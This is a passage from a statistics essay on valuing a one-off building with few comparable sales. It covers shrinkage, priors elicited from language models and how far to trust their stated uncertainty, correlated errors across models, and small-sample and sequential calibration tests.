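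A third remedy, the robust mixture, combines an informative prior with a more cautious one, and the weight between them shifts with the data. For the lighthouse, suppose the bank is 90% sure that unusual buildings are like ordinary homes, with a spread of 0.10. It gives the other 10% to a spread of 0.25, and gives each spread the weight of ten observations. The eight comparables are about 29 times more probable under the second prior, so the weight on the first falls from 90% to 24%. The resulting 90% range is 0.67 to 1.60 million. Eight sales could shift the weight this far only because the bank had given the alternative some probability at the start.

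These remedies work when data on the exceptional case conflict with the group. Clemente had 45 attempts, but the lighthouse has no recent sale of its own. If it differs from the eight comparables, say because of damp in the tower, the bank can't learn this from their prices, whatever prior it uses. It can only inspect the building or widen the range in advance.

People often examine a case because it stands out, and this selection makes matters worse. Hoff and Tokdar describe a study that tests a sample of pupils in every school in a county and singles out one school as underperforming. The school's staff will want a range that is right when their school is the one selected, not just on average. Hoff and Tokdar prove that, with bell-shaped noise, any method that guarantees this for the group with the most extreme result must produce ranges with infinite expected width. Their method borrows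 from the other groups to get close to the desired coverage for plausible values, but its ranges are wider than those that are right only on average.

### Correcting a model's probabilities from few outcomes

Shrinkage can also correct a model's stated confidence. Suppose a system estimates the chance that a building will sell above its valuation. Of the buildings given a 70% chance, 60% of chapels and 50% of towers might actually do so. Correcting the estimates for each type requires past outcomes of that type, and there may be only a handful.

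Li and Yang (2026), in *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels*, work out how much such types, which they call questions, can learn from one another. Each of $m$ questions has $n$ labels, or known outcomes, and its own curve that turns the model's stated probability into the true one. They assume that a higher stated probability never means a lower true one. Let $d$ be the most that any question's curve differs from a shared curve, and let $v$ measure how much that difference itself changes along the curve. For the best method, the worst-case average excess Brier score is, up to constant factors,

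$$(mn)^{-2/3} + \min\left\{d^2, \frac1n\right\} + \min\left\{d^2, v^2, \left(\frac vn\right)^{2/3}\right\}.$$

The first term is the error from learning the shared curve, which the method can do from all $mn$ labels. The second is the error from each question's offset, the constant amount by which its curve lies above or below the shared one. The method can either learn the offset from that question's own $n$ labels or ignore it and accept an error of up to $d^2$. The third term is the error from any remaining difference in shape, which the method must also either learn from the question's own labels or ignore.

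In their example, 300 questions have 16 labels each. Ignoring constant factors, estimating each question from its own labels alone gives an excess score of about 0.16. Pooling all 4,800 labels makes it possible to estimate the shared curve to within about 0.0035. Each question's offset can still add as much as 1/16, or about 0.06, so most of the remaining error can come from what is particular to each question. If the questions differ by less than about $1/\sqrt n$, which is 25 percentage points here, ignoring the offsets does as well as estimating them, again up to constant factors.

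The questions can also share the decision about how strongly to correct. In simulations, Li and Yang chose a correction method separately for each question by testing it on that question's own labels. The error was typically about 2.5 times that of the best single method, and as high as 14.6 times. When they chose one method for all the questions together, the error was at most 1.4 times that of the best single method.

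### What other questions cannot reveal

Some information remains out of reach even with infinitely many other questions. Suppose that each question is a coin with its own fixed chance of heads, and that we see one toss of each. Half of the tosses come up heads. We would see this if all the coins were fair, or if half always landed heads and the other half always landed tails. But if our own coin came up heads, its chance of doing so again is 50% in the first case and 100% in the second. Li and Yang cite Robbins for the best compromise, predicting a 75% chance of heads after heads and 25% after tails. Its expected squared error is 1/16 higher than necessary in both cases, and no other rule can do better in both.

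A second toss of each coin would settle this example, because the two tosses would always agree in the second case and only half the time in the first. With $n$ labels per question, a subtler ambiguity remains. Li and Yang prove that it adds at most $2^{-n}$ to the expected Brier score if the number of questions is unlimited. That is 0.004 with eight labels and less than 0.001 with ten. They also prove that in the worst case the loss is at least

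$$\frac{3.58^{-n}}{72\sqrt n},$$

however many other questions there are.

The ambiguity matters mainly when a question has very few labels of its own. If the coins' chances follow the Jeffreys prior, the ratio of the loss from not knowing this to the error that would remain even if we knew it is 1 with one label, 1/2 with two, and 1/42 with five.

The results on pooling apply to the average across questions, and Li and Yang leave open whether a method can give the same guarantee for the worst question. A method could therefore do badly on an unusual question while doing well on average. For a question without any labels, such as one about a kind of building that has never sold, the method can use the shared curve but can't learn how much that question differs from it.

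### Learning how individual people use a rating scale

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies empirical Bayes to people's ratings of chatbot answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Developers use these ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. Some raters give high scores to nearly everything, and others use only a small part of the scale. Raj's method fits a line for each rater that converts the reward model's score into that person's rating, then shrinks the line's slope and height towards the average over all raters.

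He tested it on 1,394 people who had each given at least six ratings. The figures are typical errors on held-out ratings, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Correction | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One line for everybody | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Shrinkage reduced the error by 8.6% compared with a single line for all raters. Most of this gain came from giving each rater a separate line, which alone reduced the error by 7.0%. When Raj tested the method on entire conversations left out of the fitting, the gain was 5.9%. That smaller figure is probably a better guide to new cases, because ratings within one conversation resemble one another.

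Shrinkage matters more for raters with little data. Unshrunken lines needed about 20 ratings per person to match the single line. Shrunken lines did better than the single line from five ratings onward, but worse at around three. Raj's estimates of the noise and of the differences between raters imply that the population average counts for about as much as five of a rater's own ratings in setting the height of the line.

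He also checked whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English could replace individual data. Only gender had a detectable effect. It changed the height of the line but explained less than 2% of the variation. The obvious reference classes were therefore nearly useless here, and a few of the person's own ratings were more informative.

The method depends on the differences being roughly bell-shaped. Raj's formula, which uses a short pilot to predict how much shrinkage will help, was accurate to within 0.2 percentage points on four collections of ratings. On a fifth, in which people compared answers on a five-step scale, it predicted a gain of 18%, but the actual gain was 0.5%.

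Even where the method worked well on average, it made predictions worse than the single line did for 28.1% of raters, and better for the other 71.9%. It pulls raters with few ratings hardest towards the average, and Raj warns that these raters may disproportionately come from underrepresented groups. He recommends checking their results separately whenever a decision depends on people with unusual views.

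## Can a language model's knowledge replace missing cases?

Shrinkage works only if the bank has related cases to draw on, and it may have no useful records of windmills or chapels. But a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about unusual buildings, their buyers and their repair bills. If the bank can turn this knowledge into a prior, it can combine that prior with its eight comparables. The benefit depends on how accurate the prior is and how many sales the bank treats it as equivalent to.

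### Turning background knowledge into a prior

Prior elicitation means questioning someone who knows a subject in order to express their beliefs as a probability distribution. This takes training and time with human experts, while a language model responds in seconds. The prompt describes the unknown quantity and asks for a best guess, a standard deviation and usually the reasoning behind them. It should also make clear that the standard deviation refers to uncertainty about that quantity. For example, if the quantity is the average error for converted towers, the standard deviation may be fairly small even though individual sales vary widely.

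Suppose the bank asks a language model how far off the bank's valuation system is, on average, for converted towers. The model's answer is that the system probably values them about 10% too high because few lenders will finance them, so the mean log ratio of price to estimate should be about −0.10. The eight comparables instead average 0.039, and that average has a sampling variance of 0.0078. The bank can combine the two with the shrinkage formula for a noisy average, using the model's guess in place of the average over all building types and the guess's stated standard deviation in place of $\tau$. The result is the mean of the posterior, the distribution after taking the data into account.

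If the model outputs a standard deviation of 0.05, its guess carries as much weight as 25 sales, and the valuation falls to 0.94 million. If it outputs 0.15, the guess carries as much weight as about 3 sales, and the valuation is 1.00 million. The bank therefore needs to know whether the standard deviation a model outputs reflects how large its errors usually are.

### Worth about five observations

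*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 178 statistics that few people are likely to have published. The researchers took large data sets on health, startup funding and job postings, and picked out groups using up to three random conditions. One statistic was the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have high cholesterol. The researchers compared each model's prior for a statistic with an estimate that combined an uninformative prior with data from a few random members of the group.

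They conclude that the models' priors were about as informative as five observations. The table gives results for OpenAI's o4-mini. The first figure in each cell is how often the model's prior alone was closer to the truth than the observations alone. The second is how often the prior combined with the observations was closer than the observations alone.

| Subject | 5 observations | 10 | 20 | 30 |
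|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job postings | 37.0% / 71.4% | 21.7% / 69.0% | 13.0% / 68.1% | 8.7% / 70.5% |
| Startup funding | 50.8% / 69.6% | 50.8% / 76.5% | 49.2% / 80.1% | 50.8% / 81.6% |
| Health | 74.3% / 70.4% | 59.5% / 65.1% | 47.3% / 56.6% | 37.8% / 50.4% |

For job postings, the model's prior was usually less accurate than an estimate from five observations, but combining the two still improved the estimate about 70% of the time. This can happen because the prior's errors have a different source and partly cancel those of the data. For health, adding the prior no longer helped once there were 30 observations. For startup funding, a sample of 30 companies was more accurate than the prior no more often than a sample of five, probably because a few companies raise enormous sums and even 30 companies give a poor estimate of the average.

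These win rates don't reflect the size of the errors. In average error, most models were no better than five observations, and some were much worse. Renda and colleagues also scored the whole distributions with the continuous ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule. On that score, only one of the 18 combinations of model and subject beat five observations, and only by 1%. So "about five" observations is a generous estimate of how much information the priors as a whole provide.

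The models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. On health, a smaller stated standard deviation tended to go with a smaller error, but on the other two subjects it was a poor guide. Changing the prompt, temperature or reasoning effort made no important difference. If a model states a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.15 for the lighthouse, the bank has little reason to think the guess is three times as accurate.

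### From one observation to 590

Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, measure a model's knowledge by how much data could replace it. Let $e_{\text{LLM}}$ be the language model's average error on some prediction task, and $e_N$ the average error of a conventional algorithm trained on $N$ cases. The equivalent sample size is

$$N^* = \min\{N : e_N \le e_{\text{LLM}}\}.$$

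GPT-4 was given short descriptions of people from a long-running American household survey, including their age, job, education and health, and was asked to predict one further fact about each person. The table gives lower limits for $N^*$ at 95% confidence.

| Predicted fact | GPT-4's error | Compared with a random forest | Compared with a penalized regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a home | 24% wrong | 590 | 676 |
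| Drinks alcohol | 40% wrong | 41 | 59 |
| Hourly wage | 12.50 (typical error) | 17 | 20 |
| Smokes | 23% wrong | 1 | 1 |

GPT-4 was wrong about as often on smoking as on home ownership, yet its knowledge was worth data from at least 590 people for home ownership and possibly only one person for smoking. This is probably because most people don't smoke, so even a rule that calls everyone a non-smoker does well.

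The figure of 590 people is compatible with Renda and colleagues' five observations because the tasks differ. Five observations can be used to estimate an average directly, while a random forest has to learn from scratch how some twenty characteristics relate to home ownership. An algorithm designed from the start to focus on age and marital status would need fewer people.

If language models can replace data, clinical trials could in principle recruit fewer patients. Arai, Selby and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?*, using the records of 468 prostate cancer patients at 125 sites. They asked two models for priors on how the number of side effects varies between sites, and compared these with a prior from an earlier statistical study. In their table, five of the twelve combinations of model, prompt and temperature did better than the earlier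 prior, one tied and six did worse, although they write that all the models' priors did better. All the differences are small compared with the variation between test runs. The best prior came from a prompt that didn't name the disease, so knowledge of the disease can't explain its advantage.

### A harder comparison

An uninformative prior is easy to beat. Statisticians with little data often use a form of shrinkage, in which the prior assumes every effect is close to zero and the data determine how close. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) compared language models with the best of several such methods.

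The tasks are regressions, which predict an outcome such as a house price from several features. Each feature's coefficient is the amount the outcome changes with that feature. A language model supplies a guess and a standard deviation for every coefficient. These serve as priors, which the regression combines with as few as 20 observations. The guesses came from Claude Opus 4.7 for three of the four main benchmarks and from the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for the fourth, New York.

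| Benchmark, with 20 observations | Change in prediction error from the model's prior |
|---|---|
| New York house sales, 2026 | −5.8% |
| California houses, simulated prices | −3.2% |
| Progression of diabetes | −0.8% |
| California houses, real prices | +25% |

Only the New York gain is clear. It shrank to 2.2% with 50 observations and disappeared with 100. The bad result on real California prices came from a few extreme houses, and without them the model's prior was slightly better than the others.

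Zou and Liu then chose 18 more problems by a rule they had written in advance. With 20 observations, the model's guesses reduced the error on six of them by 1.7% to 7.4%, made little difference on eight, and increased the error on four by 8.8% to 57%. Two of those four are artificial data sets whose descriptions don't match how their creators generated the numbers, so knowledge could not have helped. All 18 results come from the small Gemini model, and a stronger one might do better.

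### Knowledge or memory?

A model might also do well because it has seen the test data. The California and diabetes data appear in hundreds of tutorials, often with the fitted coefficients. A model that recalled those coefficients would look knowledgeable, but its success would not show that it could judge a one-off case such as a lighthouse.

Zou and Liu first replaced the feature names with labels such as "feature_1", and Claude gave every coefficient a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which is a standard way of expressing ignorance. The useful information therefore comes from the names, but a model could use a name either to reason about a feature or to recall a published result.

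The New York data help separate these explanations. They cover 1,434 sales from May and June 2026, after the model's training ended, so it can't have memorized them. It may still have used general facts from its training, such as how much more people pay for larger houses, but the bank is hoping for that kind of knowledge.

In another test, the researchers gave the columns neutral names and attached the true descriptions to the wrong columns. In all 20 rearrangements, the model's guesses followed the descriptions. They also built three problems from known formulas, such as the drop in pressure along a pipe, without giving the model the formulas. The model got the direction of every real effect right and assigned exactly zero effect to every irrelevant variable, but its estimates of the effects' sizes were far from correct. If this carries over to buildings, the bank can trust a model more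 on whether damp lowers a price than on how much.

*AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2024) predicted urinary tract infections in people with dementia from sensors in their homes. With a language model's prior, about 15 labeled days were enough to reach an accuracy that took over six months longer with an uninformative prior. The data were private, so the language model can't have seen them, but an uninformative prior is a weak comparison.

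### Use the guess, but not its stated certainty

The standard deviations in Zou and Liu's study were as unreliable as the ranges that Hobor and colleagues tested. Depending on the problem, the models' 95% ranges contained between 10% and 100% of the true coefficients. But the guesses themselves were often useful, so Zou and Liu kept them and used the data to determine how much to trust them.

Suppose there are $p$ coefficients for unrelated features. Let $z_j$ be the estimate of the $j$-th coefficient from the data alone, with sampling variance $V$, and let $m_j$ be the model's guess. The variance for the prior is

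$$\hat\tau^2 = \max\left(0,\ \frac1p\sum_{j=1}^{p}(z_j-m_j)^2 - V\right).$$

This is nearly the calculation that Efron and Morris used for baseball players, with the model's guesses in place of the group average. If the guesses are no further from the data than noise would put them, $\hat\tau^2$ is close to zero and the regression gives them a lot of weight. It gives them little weight if they are much further away. The model's stated standard deviations don't appear in the formula.

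Zou and Liu tested this protection on a task with randomly drawn coefficients, which made the model's guesses worthless. With the model's own standard deviations, the prior raised the logarithmic score (lower is better) by 0.095 compared with a plain zero-centered prior. Setting the scale from the data cut this increase to 0.023, and a robust mixture cut it to 0.010. When the guesses were good, setting the scale from the data did slightly worse than using the model's own standard deviations, which gave errors 0.5% to 2.5% lower on three benchmarks.

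For the lighthouse, the bank has only one gap to learn from, the difference of 0.139 between the model's guess and the comparables. This makes $\hat\tau^2$ equal to $0.139^2 - 0.0078$, or about 0.0115, and the valuation comes to 0.98 million. But a single gap can be large or small by chance, and Zou and Liu's proof that the method beats ignoring the model requires at least five coefficients. The bank could estimate $\tau^2$ more reliably by asking the model about many types of building for which it already knows the system's average error.

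### Why twenty answers are worth about one

Averaging many answers from one model barely improved its estimates on Fermi questions, because most of the error was common to all the answers. The same problem affects priors. If each answer's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of $K$ answers has error variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

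Averaging 20 answers would reduce the error variance by 95% if their errors were independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.95, the reduction is only 4.75%, and it can't exceed 5% however many answers are averaged.

Zou and Liu measured correlations between 0.92 and 0.99, whether they repeated the same prompt or rephrased it. Averaging 20 answers brought the guesses no closer to the truth. Capstick and colleagues had combined answers to 100 rephrased prompts. Zou and Liu tried a similar method with 20 rephrasings, and it didn't help either.

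Treating a model's repeated answers as independent evidence produces overconfident estimates. Suppose a 90% range based on one answer contains the truth 90% of the time. Treating 20 answers as independent makes the range less than a quarter as wide, although their average is hardly more accurate than one answer. If the answers' errors have a correlation of 0.95, the new range contains the truth only about 29% of the time. For the lighthouse, 20 guesses, each with a stated standard deviation of 0.15, would count for 55 sales instead of 3 and outweigh the eight real ones.

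The same thing happened in Zou and Liu's data. As they pooled more answers this way, the coverage of nominal 90% ranges fell from 76% to 10% on the diabetes benchmark, and from 42% to zero on the simulated California prices. A safer method is to average the answers' variances and add the variance between the guesses, so that repeating the question never makes the result more certain by itself.

Part of the shared error comes from confusing two price differences. In a regression that already includes size, the bathroom coefficient measures the value of an extra bathroom in a house of the same size. The models tended to give the overall price difference between houses with two and three bathrooms, which partly reflects size because houses with more bathrooms are usually larger. They did this even when the prompt explicitly asked for the value at the same size. This confusion accounted for 97%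 of the squared error in the guesses for California.

### Asking a different model

Models from different companies might be expected to make different mistakes, but the errors of Claude and Gemini in Zou and Liu's study correlated at 0.89 to 0.99. Other tasks leave more room for disagreement. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

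$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2,$$

and no number of additional judges with the same correlation could raise it above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. More accurate models may not solve this problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they share more of their errors.

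*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. This figure overstates how much the models' mistakes overlap, because Spiro measured errors against what happened. Two forecasters who both give a coin toss 50% have identical errors by that measure, though neither has made a mistake.

Averaging does help somewhat in forecasting. For $K$ forecasts $p_k$ with average $\bar p$, and an outcome $y$ of 0 or 1,

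$$(\bar p-y)^2 = \frac1K\sum_k (p_k-y)^2 - \frac1K\sum_k (p_k-\bar p)^2.$$

The average forecast therefore improves on the typical single forecast by exactly the variance of the forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142, which implies that the runs differed from their average by about ten percentage points. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) also reports that single runs vary a lot and that averaging them is important. Runs that search the web can find different evidence, so their forecasts can differ and averaging can help.

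A weaker model can improve a combined forecast more than a stronger one if its errors differ from those of the other models. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to combine five forecasts per question. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy, but leaving it out of the best combination lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. They chose and scored the combination on the same 113 questions, so the exact figures may be partly due to luck.

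### When no sale can check the guess

A bank is most likely to ask a model for help with a building that has no good comparables, but the model's training data probably contains the least about such buildings. Hobor and colleagues found that models added clear value on familiar topics but performed poorly on specialized health data. The equivalent sample size ranged from one to several hundred across four questions about the same group of people, so the bank can't assume that an equivalent sample size measured on one subject applies to another. It also can't measure one for lighthouses, because that would take many lighthouse sales.

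Suppose the lighthouse has a working foghorn, which none of the comparables has. The model's guess is that the foghorn lowers the price by 15%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The eight sales would be equally likely whether the true effect was zero or 40%, so the posterior for the effect is the same as the model's prior. The sales can't correct the guess or show how far to trust it.

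The bank can still test the model on similar questions that have known answers, such as how much church bells, a railway line or a flight path lowers the price of a home. If the model's guesses are typically off by 15 percentage points, the bank should use a margin of error of 15 points instead of the stated 5. Even 15 points may be too small, because people have written far more about flight paths than about foghorns.

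Correcting the standard deviation in this way widens the range only modestly. The comparables' log errors have a standard deviation of 0.25. Adding an independent uncertainty of 0.05 raises it to 0.255, and adding 0.15 raises it to 0.29. An error in the guess matters more. If foghorns don't affect prices at all, the model's guess makes the valuation 15% too low, and nothing in the bank's file would reveal the mistake.

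## How can a few outcomes show whether the uncertainty was honest?

The lighthouse's sale will give the bank one outcome, and the other odd buildings that the system values will give it a few more. Suppose the system has stated 90% ranges for ten such buildings, and seven of the ranges contained the price. That looks like overconfidence, but a calibrated system does that badly or worse fairly often:

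$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{10}{k}\,0.9^k\,0.1^{10-k} \approx 7\%.$$

If a system's ranges contain the price 90% of the time, it has a 4% chance of getting 15 or fewer right out of 20. A good record is weak evidence, because a system whose ranges contain the price only 70% of the time still has a 24% chance of getting at least 16 right.

Checking forecasts of rare events takes much longer records. Suppose a system gives each of 100 buildings a 1% chance of a price collapse, and no price collapses. The chance of seeing no collapses is 37% if the true rate is 1%, and 5% if the true rate is 3%. A hundred forecasts therefore favor the lower rate by a factor of only about 8. A single collapse would have reduced the factor to 2.5.

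### Intervals for a short record

The usual error bar for a share $s$ of $n$ cases is $s \pm 1.96\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent cases follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tests this formula on simulated evaluations of language models with 3 to 100 questions. The intervals were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every question right, the formula gives an interval of zero width.

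Here are the 95% intervals for a system's true coverage after ten outcomes:

| Method | 7 of 10 ranges contained the price | 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual error bar | 42% to 98% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson interval | 40% to 89% | 72% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 39% to 89% | 72% to 100% |
| Exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) | 35% to 93% | 69% to 100% |

The Wilson interval also uses a bell curve, but it calculates the spread separately for each possible true share. The exact interval keeps every share that a binomial test would not reject. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval because the exact one is usually wider than necessary. Their main simulation gives the Bayesian method an advantage, since they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that it assumes. With other distributions, the Bayesian method still generally did no worse than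 the usual error bar.

The exact method is safer for an audit. If 7 out of 10 judgments made with 90% confidence are correct, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals just exclude 90%, although a calibrated system would get 7 or fewer right 7% of the time.

### Why calibration error misleads

ECE has a worse problem in small samples, because it counts chance deviations in both directions as error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 70% for each of five answers. The share of right answers can only be a multiple of 20%, so it always differs from 70% by at least 10 percentage points, and by 17 on average. With 100 answers, the average difference would be under 4 points. If a calibrated system gives 20 answers, five each at 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, its ECE will average about 0.15.

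Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found that this bias is largest for perfectly calibrated models. In their simulations, samples of fewer than 500 cases could reliably detect miscalibration only when it exceeded 10%, and detecting miscalibration of 2% took more than 10,000 cases. The bias matters less when a model is badly calibrated. In *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a language model's average expected calibration error on random subsets drawn from 771 questions fell only from 0.263 with 50 questions to 0.240 with 500.

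One can subtract the part of the gap that chance would produce. For a group of $n$ answers with confidence $s$ and a share $\bar y$ of right answers, the corrected squared error is

$$(s-\bar y)^2 - \frac{\bar y(1-\bar y)}{n-1}.$$

For the forecaster with five answers at 70%, the corrected estimate averages zero, as it should. But single results run from −0.05 to 0.49, and two thirds of them are negative, which a true squared error can't be. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that the correction reduces the number of cases needed when there are many groups, because the chance errors in different groups partly cancel, which can't happen with a single group of five.

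Using fewer, larger groups can make the calibration error look too small, because overconfidence on half of a group can cancel out underconfidence on the other half. For one image classifier, Kumar and colleagues measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 groups and at least twice that with smaller groups. With only 20 outcomes, the bank should leave expected calibration error (ECE) out of the audit.

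### Pooling a lighthouse with a painting

A better test for probabilities, which works without groups of similar forecasts, is to simulate many sets of outcomes from the system's probabilities and see how unusual the real set is, as *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (2023) suggests for small samples. Suppose the system gave ten events a 90% chance and ten others a 60% chance. If the system is calibrated, 15 of the 20 events should happen on average, and 11 or fewer will happen only about 3% of the time. The bank can't use the total to detect errors that offset each other, such as 90% forecasts that are too high and 60% forecasts that are too low.

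For prices, the bank can use the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability that the forecast gave to an outcome no higher than the actual one:

$$z_i = F_i(y_i).$$

Here $F_i$ is the forecast distribution for case $i$ and $y_i$ is the actual price. If the system gave an 80% chance that the lighthouse would sell for its actual price or less, the PIT is 0.8. A calibrated system's PITs spread evenly between 0 and 1, whether the objects are lighthouses or paintings. Too many values near 0 and 1 mean the forecasts are too narrow, and too many high values mean the estimates are too low.

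PITs use more of the information in each outcome than a count of hits and misses, because they distinguish a narrow miss from a huge one. We can test whether forecasts are too narrow by converting each PIT to the matching value on a standard bell curve, squaring these values and adding them up. For a calibrated system, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are outcomes. The system has to provide whole distributions, not just ranges, and must never assign zero probability to a possible price. A PIT of exactly 0 or 1 would make the sum infinite, and dropping it would discard the worst miss.

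The test also assumes that outcomes are independent, which a property crash would violate. If misses within a year have a correlation of 0.1, the formula that Kohli used for language-model judges makes 20 outcomes worth about 7 independent ones. Pooling can also hide offsetting errors. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, note that PITs can look evenly spread even when forecasts were too low in one period and too high in the next. Similarly, ranges that are too narrow for towers could offset ranges that are too wide for chapels.

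### Comparison with a simple baseline

Proper scores can also combine unlike cases, but an average score means little on its own because some buildings are harder to value than others. The bank can fix this by comparing the system's score with that of a simple baseline on the same buildings. The baseline could be the system's estimate with the same percentage range every time. Buildings that are hard for both then have less effect on the difference between the scores.

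If the differences are independent, with average $d$ and standard deviation $s$, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs roughly $6.2\,(s/d)^2$ cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the better forecaster. That is about 25 cases if the average difference is half a standard deviation, and about 155 if it is a fifth of a standard deviation.

The bank shouldn't simply count which forecaster wins more often. Suppose every building has a 3% chance of a price collapse, and the baseline forecasts 3% while the system forecasts 1%. In 54% of years with 20 buildings, no price collapses, so the system wins all 20 comparisons even though the baseline is exactly right. Tests that randomly flip the signs of the differences between the forecasters' scores have a similar weakness, because they assume that wins and losses of the same size are equally likely when the forecasters are equally good.

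Beating the baseline shows that the system's extra judgment about each building is worth having. The system may still be poorly calibrated, since the baseline may be bad.

### Looking at the record after every sale

Ordinary tests assume that someone chose the number of outcomes in advance, but the bank's staff will check the results whenever a sale goes badly. Checking five times at even intervals with a standard two-sided test raises the chance of at least one false alarm from 5% to about 14%.

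A test based on betting avoids this. The bank starts with a score of 1, doubles it whenever a 90% range misses, and multiplies it by 8/9 whenever a range contains the price. If each range really has a 90% chance of containing the price, the expected multiplier is

$$0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times \tfrac89 = 1,$$

so the score has no tendency to grow. Statisticians call such a multiplier an e-value. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 says that the running product $e_t$ satisfies

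$$P\left(\text{there is a } t \text{ with } e_t \ge \tfrac1\alpha\right) \le \alpha.$$

The bank can therefore check the score after every sale and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm. In exchange, it needs stronger evidence than a test planned for a fixed number of outcomes. After 15 hits in 20, the score is only about 5.5, although a binomial test planned for 20 outcomes would reject calibration.

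These multipliers amount to a bet that the true coverage is 80%. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) describes a method that instead sets the bet by fitting a distribution to the earlier PITs. Grob and colleagues applied this method to inflation forecasts and found that some models became badly overconfident in particular periods, such as the global financial crisis. Tests on the full record often missed these failures. However, Grob and colleagues set the first ten multipliers to 1 so that the method had some data to fit. Doing the same would use up half of the bank's first year, so a fixed bet suits the bank better.

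Slow sales complicate the calculation. It requires each range to have a 90% chance of being right given all the outcomes already counted, but the system may have stated the range before those outcomes were known. For regular forecasts made $h$ periods ahead, Grob and colleagues use a modified rule that multiplies the threshold by $e\ln h$, where $e$ is Euler's number. For monthly forecasts made a year ahead, the factor is about 6.8.

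### Past sales with the price hidden

The bank can get more outcomes by having the system value buildings that have already sold, with the price hidden. This assumes that the system doesn't know the prices, that it uses only information available before each sale, and that past sales resemble future ones. The first condition is hard to check for a language model. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) that such tests are difficult when nobody outside the company that built a model knows what its training data contains. Sales made after training ended are safest, as long as the system can't look them up.

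The bank cannot usefully test the conformal range on the eight comparables. Suppose it hides each building in turn and sets the range by the largest error among the other seven. Only the building with the largest error of all can fall outside its range, so seven of the eight will fall inside whether the valuation system is good or bad.

### Checks that need no outcome

Some mistakes show up before any sale. Suppose the system puts a 30% chance on damp in the tower, and a 50% chance on a price below 0.8 million if there is damp and 10% if there isn't. These answers imply a chance of

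$$0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 22\%$$

for a price below 0.8 million. If the system says 10% when asked directly, the two figures are 12 points apart, so at least one of them is off by 6 points or more.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven current models problems of this kind with known correct probabilities. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points from those implied by its other answers. For every model, larger gaps tended to accompany larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Part of this correlation is automatic, because a large gap means at least one of the two answers is wrong.

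Potash also reworded the questions to see which gaps persisted. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging its answers over several wordings would reduce them. Many of Gemini's gaps persisted. Stable answers don't prove that a model is accurate, because it can make the same mistake in every wording.

Inconsistent probabilities can prove miscalibration. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. For each item, they asked it separately about three labels, exactly one of which applied. Its three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1, so they were too high overall, whichever labels were right. The bank could run the same check by asking separately about price bands that together cover every possible price.

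Passing such checks proves much less than failing them. A forecaster who says 50% to every yes-or-no question is consistent across a question, its negation and any rewording. Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters based on eight language models and found that inconsistency on one check, of conditional probabilities, had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting errors on prediction-market questions. For the negation check, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions but −0.36 on questions from news articles. Some of the link probably arises because stronger models are better at both forecasting and staying consistent.

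Forcing forecasts to be consistent doesn't reliably make them accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, moving forecasts to a nearby consistent set removed all the measured consistency violations but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. When a language model with no special training was asked to reconcile the forecasts, it also removed every violation, but the Brier score got 4% worse. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites some evidence for the reverse effect, from a study in which training a model on forecasting outcomes also made its forecasts more consistent.

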